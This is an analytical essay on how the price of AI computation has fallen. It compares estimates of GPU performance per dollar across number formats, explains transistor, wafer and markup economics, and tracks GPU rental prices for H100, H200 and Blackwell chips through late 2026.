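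The H100 was also a fairly low starting point. At 2023 prices, it offered only 27% more bit-operations per dollar than its predecessor, Nvidia's 2020 A100. From the A100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose 3.7-fold in 5.3 years, a halving time of 2.8 years. The halving time would be somewhat shorter if the A100's price were treated as 2020 dollars, since Epoch AI applies the same dollar price in every quarter and adjusts from there. So part of the 2025 jump made up for slow progress just before it. This also explains how Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, can put the doubling time since the early 2010s at roughly 2.5 years and describe Blackwell as continuing that pattern.

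Epoch AI lists several limits of the series:

- **Peak speed.** Complete systems may improve less than the peak speeds of single chips. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Chinese labs could match top US supercomputers with the older H200 at a cost premium of about 50% for training. This suggests that Blackwell is about 1.5 times better value in a complete system, compared with 1.7 to 2.3 times in Epoch AI's figures for single chips.
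- **Chip prices only.** Servers, networks and buildings are extra. Most chips also keep one price throughout, so the series misses later discounts.
- **Uncertain sales.** Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. In this series the errors matter only when they change the mix of chips.
- **Some chips at close to cost.** Epoch AI prices Amazon's chips, like Google's, at close to what they cost to produce.

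The low prices of Google's and Amazon's chips raise average performance per dollar but don't seem to explain its growth. In the last quarter, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of performance. Without them, that quarter's average would be about 6% lower. For Nvidia's main chips alone, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold between the first quarter and the last, slightly more than for all chips together.

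### From the P100 to the GB300

In 2016 Nvidia released the P100, its first data-centre GPU with circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Performance per dollar therefore doubled 5.2 times in 9.2 years, or once every 1.8 years. This result depends heavily on the number format used in the comparison.

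The factor of 200 is in bit-operations. At 16 bits, Epoch AI's hardware data give 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the P100 and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for the GB300's processor, Blackwell Ultra, which is only about 130 times as fast. Most of the difference between 130 and 200 comes from Blackwell Ultra's speed with 4-bit numbers. A chip usually doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long, which leaves its bit-weighted score unchanged. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that Blackwell Ultra is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its score is about 50% higher at 4 bits than at 16.

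The table repeats the calculation with other ways of counting, using the same price ratio each time.

| How operations are counted | GB300's speed relative to P100 | Performance per dollar relative to P100 | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by bits | 200× | 37× | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 16-bit on both chips | 130× | 24× | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 16-bit on the P100, 4-bit on the GB300, unweighted | 740× | 130× | 7.1 | 1.3 |
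| 32-bit on both chips, without Tensor Cores | 8.4× | 1.5× | 0.6 | 15 |

Number formats narrower than 16 bits thus contribute about 0.6 of the 5.2 doublings if each operation is weighted by its number of bits. They contribute 2.5 of 7.1 doublings if a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. That assumption is reasonable only for a developer whose model trains just as well with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room for formats to shrink further.

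The last row looks poor because Nvidia stopped prioritizing ordinary 32-bit circuits. The problem is smaller than the row suggests for developers with 32-bit data, because they can process that data on Tensor Cores in a 19-bit format called TF32. The GB300 is about 126 times as fast in TF32 as the P100 is at 32 bits.

Much of the 16-bit gain came in a single year. The V100, which Nvidia released in 2017 with the first Tensor Cores, was about six times as fast at 16 bits as the P100. From the V100 to the GB300, 16-bit speed rose about 21-fold in eight years, doubling every 1.9 years. Prices rose too, so performance per dollar must have doubled more slowly. A forecaster who starts from the P100 assumes that another invention as useful as Tensor Cores will arrive about every nine years.

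The same problem affects another of Epoch AI's examples. In its overview of AI chips, Epoch AI lists launch prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100, and calculates that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. But at 16 bits the H100 is about 52 times as fast, so it performs only about nine times as much computation per dollar. The figure of seventeen fits a comparison between 8-bit operations on the H100 and 16-bit operations on the P100.

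### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected data on all 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025, instead of relying on two chips. For each characteristic, they fitted one trend to all the GPUs and another to the fastest GPU from each year.

| Characteristic | Yearly growth, all GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Yearly growth, fastest GPU each year |
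|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 | 58% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 | 30% |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 | 23% |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 | 9% |

Rising prices offset a good part of the gain in speed. Speed per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit computation and 31% for 32-bit, which correspond to halving times of 2.0 and 2.5 years. It grew slightly more slowly for the fastest GPUs because their prices rose more quickly. These rates use nominal dollars and would be a little higher after adjusting for inflation.

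The price data are the weak point. Nvidia does not usually publish an official price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find much faster growth in speed than Epoch AI, which finds 36% a year at 16 bits and 28% at 32 bits. For speed per dollar, the two groups nearly agree at 32 bits, but at 16 bits Epoch AI finds growth of 30% a year and Del Sozzo and colleagues find 41%. The results differ because Epoch AI includes many chips from companies other than Nvidia, and because the groups treat Tensor Cores differently. Epoch AI analyses Tensor Cores separately from a chip's ordinary circuits, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster, arguing that both compete for space on the same chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues also use 32-bit speeds for 16-bit arithmetic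 before 2016, when Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits, and count the 19-bit TF32 format as 32-bit from 2020.

Combining the circuits in one trend seems right for describing what developers could buy, since nobody training a large model would leave the Tensor Cores idle. But the combined trend averages a few large jumps into a steady rate over eighteen years, while Epoch AI's separate trends leave the jumps out. The combined rate is likely to be too fast for the future unless new jumps occur, in which case the separate rates are likely to be too slow.

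Comparing chips across number formats can produce much higher rates. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has promoted the claim that GPUs improve far faster than Moore's law, which is known as "Huang's law". In 2024 he put the improvement in performance at 1,000-fold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that this figure comes from comparing the P100 at 16 bits with the Blackwell B200 at 4 bits. It also includes a doubling from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half of the numbers if they are zero. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the B200 is only about 115 times as fast as the P100. Huang's law also doesn't take price into account.

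At the other extreme, Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study by Baily and colleagues of gaming, workstation and data-centre GPUs, which ignores Tensor Cores. In that study, the price per FLOP/s fell by about 24% a year, a halving time of 2.5 years. This is almost the same as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's result, as expected from a similar mix of GPUs and the same number format.

Memory has improved much less. Per dollar, memory size grew by 9% a year and bandwidth by 8%, so a given amount of either takes eight or nine years to halve in price. When chips sit idle because data arrives too slowly, buyers benefit less from the improvement in arithmetic than the tables suggest. Recent chips may be less affected, at least when running models rather than training them. According to the November 2026 listing on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that accounts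 for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The estimates side by side

The estimates in the table below are not fully independent. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for example, took some of their prices from Epoch AI's hardware database. The intervals are 95% for the 2022 study and 90% for the others.

| Dataset | Years | Number format | Price basis | Halving time (years) |
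|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | prices from two earlier datasets | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) |
| Epoch AI 2022, 91 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 16-bit | same | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) |
| Epoch AI 2022, 26 machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | same | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) |
| Epoch AI 2022, best value each month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | same | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) |
| Epoch AI 2023, 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | release prices or cloud rents, constant dollars | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) |
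| Rahman 2024, leading data-centre GPUs | to 2024 | 16-bit and 32-bit, separately | share of server price, constant dollars | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit, with Tensor Cores | release prices, current dollars | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit, with TF32 | release prices, current dollars | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI 2026, all purchases of 24 chips | 2023–2025 | weighted by bits | estimated purchase prices, constant dollars | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) |
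| P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | weighted by bits | launch and purchase prices, constant dollars | 1.8 |
| P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 16-bit | same | 2.0 |

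## Why computation gets cheaper, and how far Moore's law explains it

Three factors determine the price of a chip's speed:

price per FLOP/s = cost per transistor × transistors per FLOP/s × markup

The markup is the selling price divided by the cost of production. Moore's law mainly affects the first factor, and it makes transistors cheaper only if the price of silicon rises more slowly than their density.

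The table applies this to three Nvidia data-centre GPUs, using Nvidia's transistor counts, 16-bit speeds and prices in current dollars. The B200's price is the midpoint of its reported range of $30,000 to $40,000.

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price | FLOP/s per transistor | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 19 | $5,700 | 1,200 | $370 |
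| H100 (2022) | 80 | 990 | $30,000 | 12,400 | $375 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | 2,200 | $35,000 | 10,600 | $170 |

Between the P100 and the H100, the price per transistor stayed the same, or fell by about a fifth after inflation. Nearly all of the fall in the price of computation came from a tenfold increase in speed per transistor. Between the H100 and the B200, speed per transistor fell slightly and the price per transistor more than halved. Cheaper manufacturing explains only part of that price drop, because Nvidia also seems to have accepted a smaller markup.

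### What a transistor costs to make

Chip factories process silicon in discs called wafers, usually 300 mm across, and cut each wafer into bare chips called dies. The cost per transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working dies.

The B200 has two dies of about 800 mm² each. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, charges roughly $17,000 per wafer. About 65 dies fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, a working pair costs about $870, or $4.20 per billion transistors.

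For decades, each new manufacturing process made a transistor's features about 30% smaller in each direction, which halved the transistor's area. Wafer prices rose slowly, so with a new process every two to three years, the cost per transistor fell by 21% to 29% a year.

Many accounts say transistors stopped getting cheaper after the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. *Cost of transistors*, an online explainer, uses figures from the chip designer Marvell in which the cost per gate (a small group of transistors) stops falling after 28 nanometres because wafer prices start to rise as fast as density. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Milind Shah of Google later presented a similar chart, which showed the cost of 100 million gates as flat or rising since 2012.

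Intel had claimed the opposite. In 2015 its engineer Vivek Singh showed a chart in which the cost per transistor kept falling, and fell faster at 14 and 10 nanometres. Or-Bach (2015), in *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, asked which estimates to believe. Both sides had a commercial interest in the answer, since Intel was promoting its own factories and Or-Bach ran a company that developed an alternative to shrinking transistors.

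Apple's phone chips suggest that the cost per transistor kept falling after 28 nanometres, but slowly. *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* (Tom's Hardware) reports analyst Ben Bajarin's estimates that a square millimetre of silicon cost Apple $0.07 in 2013 and $0.25 in 2024. Over that period, the chips went from 1 billion transistors to 20 billion with little change in size. If the size stayed the same, the cost per transistor fell 5.6-fold, halving every 4.4 years. This calculation ignores defective chips, and the prices come from unofficial sources.

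Nvidia's gaming chips also suggest that the cost per transistor has fallen since 2012. Its AD104 die has ten times as many transistors as the GK104 of 2012, so at a flat cost per transistor it would cost ten times as much. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* doubted that Nvidia was paying that much more. The two dies are almost the same size, so their costs should differ by about as much as the wafer prices. At $5,000 a wafer for the GK104 and $17,000 for the AD104, the newer die costs 3.4 times as much.

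Part of the disagreement may come from which year's prices are used. Wafers get cheaper as a process matures, so a transistor made on a new process looks cheap next to a 28-nanometre one at 2013 prices but expensive next to one at today's prices.

The evidence that costs have stopped falling is stronger for the newest processes. A 2-nanometre wafer costs about $30,000 and holds about 15% more transistors per square millimetre than a 3-nanometre one, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. Whether each transistor costs more depends on the price of the 3-nanometre wafer, for which TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives two figures. The cost per transistor barely changes if that wafer costs $25,000 to $27,000, but rises by 30% if it costs $20,000.

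Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at 5 nanometres and will cost about $11 on A16, TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports that an A16 wafer could cost as much as $45,000.

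Some of the pessimism comes from general inflation. TechInsights' *Moore's law broken?* argues that cost per transistor must rise if density grows by only 7% while two years of inflation add 8.2% to costs. That is true in current dollars, but in constant dollars cost per transistor rises only if wafer prices rise faster than general inflation.

### Rock's law

Wafers are getting more expensive largely because chip factories cost more to build. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. A leading factory now costs $20 billion to $30 billion. Forty more years of growth at that rate would raise the cost to between $20 trillion and $30 trillion, so the growth has to slow at some point.

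Larger factories also make more wafers, so the price of a transistor depends on the cost per unit of capacity. Bajarin puts the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for the 5-nanometre process and $28 billion to $30 billion for 2 nanometres and A16. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $5,300 per wafer for 5 nanometres and $9,700 for the newer processes. The increase accounts for about a third of the difference between a $17,000 wafer and a $30,000 one.

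One reason for the increase is that manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment. They kept 60% to 70% of it at the previous major transition, but the newest processes use a different transistor design and deliver power through the back of the chip. Location also affects the cost. TSMC's plans for Arizona came to $40 billion for 50,000 wafers a month on older processes, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs*.

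Bajarin argues that AI is the first market large and urgent enough to absorb these costs, and that progress would have slowed much more without it. If so, forecasts of hardware prices should take AI spending into account. A forecaster who expects that spending to level off should also expect chips to improve more slowly.

### Getting more speed from each transistor

Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the scaling rule in 1974. If engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%, it switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Each generation of chips could therefore perform about 2.8 times as many switching operations per second in the same area without running hotter.

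This rule, called Dennard scaling, broke down when engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the dimensions. A transistor has to block current when it is off, but very small ones leak. James describes this in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* as a loss of control by the gate, the part that switches the current. With the voltage fixed, multiplying the clock speed by 1.4 in each generation would double the heat per square millimetre each time. Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to add cores.

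Extra cores suit parallel work such as AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* found that, across 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, the number of cores alone explains 94% of the variation in 32-bit speed on a logarithmic scale, while clock speed alone explains less than half. These results are partly true by definition, because peak speed is the number of cores times the clock speed times the operations each core performs per cycle.

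Tensor Cores, Nvidia's circuits for multiplying matrices, made a larger difference to speed per transistor. An ordinary core uses much of its area and energy to fetch instructions and move numbers. A Tensor Core multiplies blocks of numbers with one instruction, which spreads that overhead over many operations. The V100 was six times as fast as the P100 and had about 40% more transistors (21 billion), so speed per transistor rose more than fourfold in a year.

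Narrower number formats also save transistors, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits. The table above uses 16-bit speeds throughout, so it leaves out this gain. The B200 is about four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

Fast arithmetic is useful only if data arrives in time. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains how TSMC places these stacks beside the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. Packaging also joins the B200's two dies, which matters because manufacturers cannot print a single die much larger than 800 mm².

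Memory and packaging together now cost far more than the logic dies in AI chips. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per chip, losses from failed packages at about $1,000, and the logic dies at $900. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%.

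The dispute over transistor costs therefore matters less for AI chips than it seems to. If Bajarin is right about A16, a chip with as many transistors as the B200 would cost about $1,200 more to make, which is 3% of the B200's price. Memory prices matter more, and they have fallen slowly. Better memory also makes a chip look worse in FLOP/s per dollar, even when the memory raises utilisation enough to pay for itself.

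### Why specialised chips pulled ahead

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue that computing is splitting into a fast lane and a slow lane. Tasks in the fast lane are uniform enough, and in enough demand, to justify designing a chip for them. Other tasks stay on general-purpose processors, which are improving slowly.

Their argument depends on how quickly a specialised chip becomes obsolete. Suppose one offers ten times the value for money of a CPU when it comes out. If CPUs double in value for money every 1.5 years, they catch up in five years, and the designer has little time to recover the cost of the design. If they double every four years, catching up takes 13 years. Slower progress in CPUs therefore makes specialisation more profitable. As large customers switch to specialised chips, less money is available to improve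 CPUs, which slows their progress further.

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case of the fast lane, because miners repeat one fixed calculation and cannot compete without dedicated chips. *Transformative AI and Compute* expected AI to be in the fast lane too, though no single operation defines it. The paper also noted that a chip built for one type of AI system could bring gains of several orders of magnitude. Since then, Nvidia and Google have devoted much of their chips to matrix multiplication. That probably uses up a good part of the potential gain, unless developers settle on one model design and build chips that can run nothing else.

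The split between general-purpose and specialised chips helps explain why the halving times for CPUs and GPUs diverged after 2005, but specialised chips won't necessarily keep improving quickly. A specialised chip gains a lot when designers remove the circuits its task doesn't need, but they can do that only once. After that, further gains depend on the same manufacturing processes that every other chip uses.

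### How markups distort the trend

The H100 and B200 show how much a seller's pricing can affect measured progress. The investment firm Raymond James estimated that an H100 costs $3,320 to make and a B200 more than $6,000, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. The B200 is 2.2 times as fast at 16-bit precision, so the production cost per FLOP/s fell by at most 19%. If a B200 costs $6,400 to make, as Epoch AI estimates, it fell by 13%.

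With an H100 at $30,000 and the much faster B200 at $35,000, the price per FLOP/s fell by nearly half. Nvidia's markup fell from about 9 times the production cost to about 5.5 times, which accounts for most of the improvement. The result is sensitive to the prices used. With an H100 at $25,000 and a B200 at $40,000, the price per FLOP/s fell by only 28%, and the lower markup explains a little over half of that.

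These markups overstate Nvidia's profit because they have to cover research and software. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins.

A rising markup hides progress in the same way. Nvidia's price per transistor stayed flat from the P100 to the H100, while Apple's cost per transistor fell. Nvidia may have raised its markup as demand for AI chips grew, although more expensive memory could also explain the flat price.

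Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' profits, so even an estimate of production cost doesn't isolate technical progress. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that chip designers expect wafer prices to rise by 10% to over 20% in 2027, partly because AI demand is keeping factories full. TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026) reports that when an analyst asked TSMC about its average wafer price rising by around 20% for a second year, its finance chief said that each new process has its own price. The average can therefore rise simply because customers are moving to newer, higher-priced processes.

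### Gains that can repeat and gains that happen once

A forecaster who extends a past trend needs to know which of its causes can continue.

| Source of the gain | Size of the gain | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | cost per transistor halved every 2 to 3 years until about 2012 | yes, but wafer prices now cancel most or all of the saving |
| Moving AI from CPUs to GPUs | large, but hard to measure | no, the move is complete |
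| Matrix-multiplication circuits | more than 4× per transistor in 2017 | only with another invention of this kind |
| Moving from 16 to 8 to 4 bits | about 2× per step | hardly, since few bits remain |
| Lower markups | at most about 5× for the B200, if Nvidia sold it at cost | no, and markups can rise again |
| Cheaper memory and packaging | small so far | yes, though shortages can reverse it |

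One-time gains can make the price of computation fall much faster than repeatable improvements alone would. Suppose repeatable improvements halve the price every four years, and developers also move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers over a decade. In that decade, the repeatable improvements halve the price 2.5 times and the change of format halves it twice, so the measured halving time is about 2.2 years. If nothing replaces the change of format, the halving time in the next decade is four years.

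Something may well replace Moore's law. The trend since 1945 is itself a series of one-time changes, such as from vacuum tubes to transistors and from separate transistors to integrated circuits. *Transformative AI and Compute* mentions optical computing as a possible successor. It also argues that chips can keep getting cheaper after they stop getting better, because manufacturers can spread the cost of designs and factories over more years of production, a gain that Cotra also counted on. But these savings are limited, since the design cost per chip can't fall below zero.

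### How far transistors can shrink

Epoch AI estimated when physical limits will stop the progress of GPUs. Its model predicts 32-bit speed from the number of cores and the process size (the length in a manufacturing process's name), and extends the past trend in both. Process size stops shrinking at a randomly drawn limit, which is at least about 0.5 nanometres and usually less than 3. The number of cores grows until each has only as many transistors as a core is likely to need to work. In the median of 1,000 simulations, GPUs reach the first limit in 2030 and the second in 2033. Their peak speed then levels off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

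AI chips have already passed that ceiling by using Tensor Cores, which the model leaves out. Blackwell Ultra, for example, reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The model also leaves out the stacking of transistors in layers.

The dates are also doubtful because the names of chip processes no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor. The median size limit in the model is 1.5 nanometres, and TSMC already calls its next process 1.6 nanometres, but reaching 1.5 nanometres in name doesn't mean reaching a physical limit. Epoch AI defends the measure by showing that process size has closely tracked the smallest dimension of the transistor.

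The model doesn't forecast prices. In a discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance*, its creators explained that they found price developments too hard to estimate. Epoch AI converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but this appears to be a mistake, because that is the amount of computation one GPU would perform in three years. Dividing it by the GPU's price gives the figure per dollar, which would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ for a $1,000 GPU.

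Heat sets another limit. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains that smaller transistors need less energy to switch. Below some point, the random motion of atoms could switch them by accident. Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. Epoch AI left this limit out of its model because most estimates based on it gave results similar to those from the size limits.

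Other forecasts of transistor density differ widely. The industry's 2022 roadmap expected feature sizes to level off around 2028. In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, Veedrac (2021) argued more optimistically that density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold, with the upper end depending on cheap ways to stack dies. At constant wafer prices, that increase would halve the cost per transistor 4.3 to 6.6 times, equal to 11 to 17 years of progress at Cotra's rate. If wafer prices keep rising as fast as density, transistors would not get any cheaper.

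## When the price of the same chip rises: the rental market

Many developers rent their chips, and rents do not always follow purchase prices. In Epoch AI's purchase-price series, the H100 got slightly cheaper each year from 2023 to 2025. Its rent fell much faster over those years, then rose in 2026, when the chip was four years old. By late 2026, a dollar of rent bought less computation than it had a year earlier.

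### What goes into an hourly rent

A cloud company's rental income has to cover its chips, servers and buildings, plus interest and electricity. Anything beyond that goes to staff, repairs and profit. When chips are scarce, the profit can be larger than all the costs combined.

A new server with eight B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, has a median asking price of $544,280, or about $68,000 per GPU, according to Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a price index for AI servers. Huang puts the full cost of AI infrastructure at $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of the closely related GB300s, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Together, these figures imply a full cost of roughly $104,000 per GPU, of which the server makes up about two thirds.

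The table spreads this cost over five years of continuous rental, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The interest rates come from *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, pays 7% on most of its debt, but buyers of its newer bonds want 15% or more.

| Part of the rent, per GPU-hour | Borrowing at 7% | Borrowing at 15% |
|---|---|---|
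| Chips and servers | $1.89 | $2.32 |
| Building, power equipment, network | $1.01 | $1.23 |
| Electricity | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Total | $3.07 | $3.72 |

Idle hours would raise these totals. A building that lasts longer than five years would lower them.

Rental prices depend heavily on how long the renter commits. Cape Fear Advisors collected the yearly revenue per megawatt that cloud companies earn from contracts of different lengths. The last column converts this revenue to an hourly rent per GPU, assuming 480 GPUs per megawatt.

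| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| 5 years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $2.30 to $4.40 |

By my estimate, five-year contracts are priced close to cost and short ones at about three times cost. The companies signed these contracts at different times and for different chips, so contract length may not explain the whole gap. But some gap is normal, because a five-year contract protects the owner if newer chips push rents down, and lenders offer better terms when a reliable customer has already signed.

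Rents can depart from the purchase-price trend because adding chips takes months. If demand jumps, renters bid against each other for the existing chips until more are added. Newer chips normally push down the rent of older ones by offering more computation per dollar, but they can't do that when they are sold out. Higher rents also keep old chips profitable for longer, so owners can spread the purchase price over more years, which lowers their cost per hour even as rents rise.

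### The H100 from 2023 to early 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange GPU rentals, has tracked H100 rental prices since 2023. The table uses the price history published with the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. "On demand" means renting by the hour with no commitment, and the ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
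|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

Some renters paid more than this at the peak. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, gives a high of $8 an hour and attributes the fall to supply catching up with demand, as more than 300 companies entered the market. He dates the peak to late 2024, but SemiAnalysis' composite index had already fallen by 40% by then.

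The middle of the price range for one-year H100 rentals rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis describes several causes. AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and image and video generators were using far more computation, and newly funded AI companies were looking for GPUs. Memory prices had soared, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new data centres, which kept supply off the market. AI labs also renewed their leases on old H100s, some at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

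The date at which a series ends matters a great deal here. From the first half of 2023, when one-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40, to October 2025, the H100's rent fell at a rate that would halve it every three years. If the series runs to March 2026, the halving time is about eight years. (Both figures leave out what renters gain by moving to newer chips.)

### H200 and B200 rents later in 2026

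Rents for newer chips swung more widely. In early March, the index company Ornn listed the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory, at about $2.00 an hour and the B200 at $2.31. Six weeks later the B200 rented for $4.95. The H200 reached $7 in May and then fell about 40% in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. In mid-June it rented for between $3.47 and $3.78, according to FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), a forecast of H200 rents.

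Then rents climbed again. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) said that "GPU supply has gone to zero." By late November, the market rate for an H200 was $6.53 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), and a B200 rented for $9.52 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Both rents had more than tripled since March.

Large customers were paying similar prices. Rallies' *Google Signs $920M Monthly Deal for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs* (2026) describes a contract with SpaceX that runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and works out at $11.50 per GPU-hour. Either side can end SpaceX's leases on 90 days' notice, so the price is closer to that of a short rental than to that of a contract lasting almost three years.

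### Unsold servers in November 2026

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply." Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary of the report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). One buyer, Eugene Cheah of Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average.

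SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh adds that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to other customers at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. On Ornn's index, the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October and the H200 16% from its recent peak. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* later gave brokers' accounts of AI startups that had rented more servers than they could use.

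The reported causes include new US export rules that stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which left more chips for US customers. Borrowing had also become more expensive, and delays in building data centres had reduced demand for chips.

Not all rents fell. Elon Musk said that rents for the large clusters used to train models were still rising, though he has an interest in saying so because he rents them out. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rent fell by 5.7% but the B200's rose by 4.7%, and EconoTimes also reported gains for the H100 and H200. Even a 40% fall would leave a $9.52 rent at about $5.70, more than double the B200's price in March.

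### What the rent indexes measure

CF Benchmarks (2026), which runs one of the newer indexes, wrote in July that no single reference price for renting H100s was widely established. The existing indexes cover different parts of the market:

- **SemiAnalysis' one-year contract index** is a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, checked against actual transactions. Most rentals by value are long contracts, whose prices the parties negotiate privately.
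- **SemiAnalysis' composite index** is an hourly average of prices from many cloud companies, combined with the survey for the H100. It gives the most weight to the largest clouds, such as Amazon's.
- **Silicon Data's H100 index** draws on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusts for differences between H100 systems, according to Silicon Data (2025).
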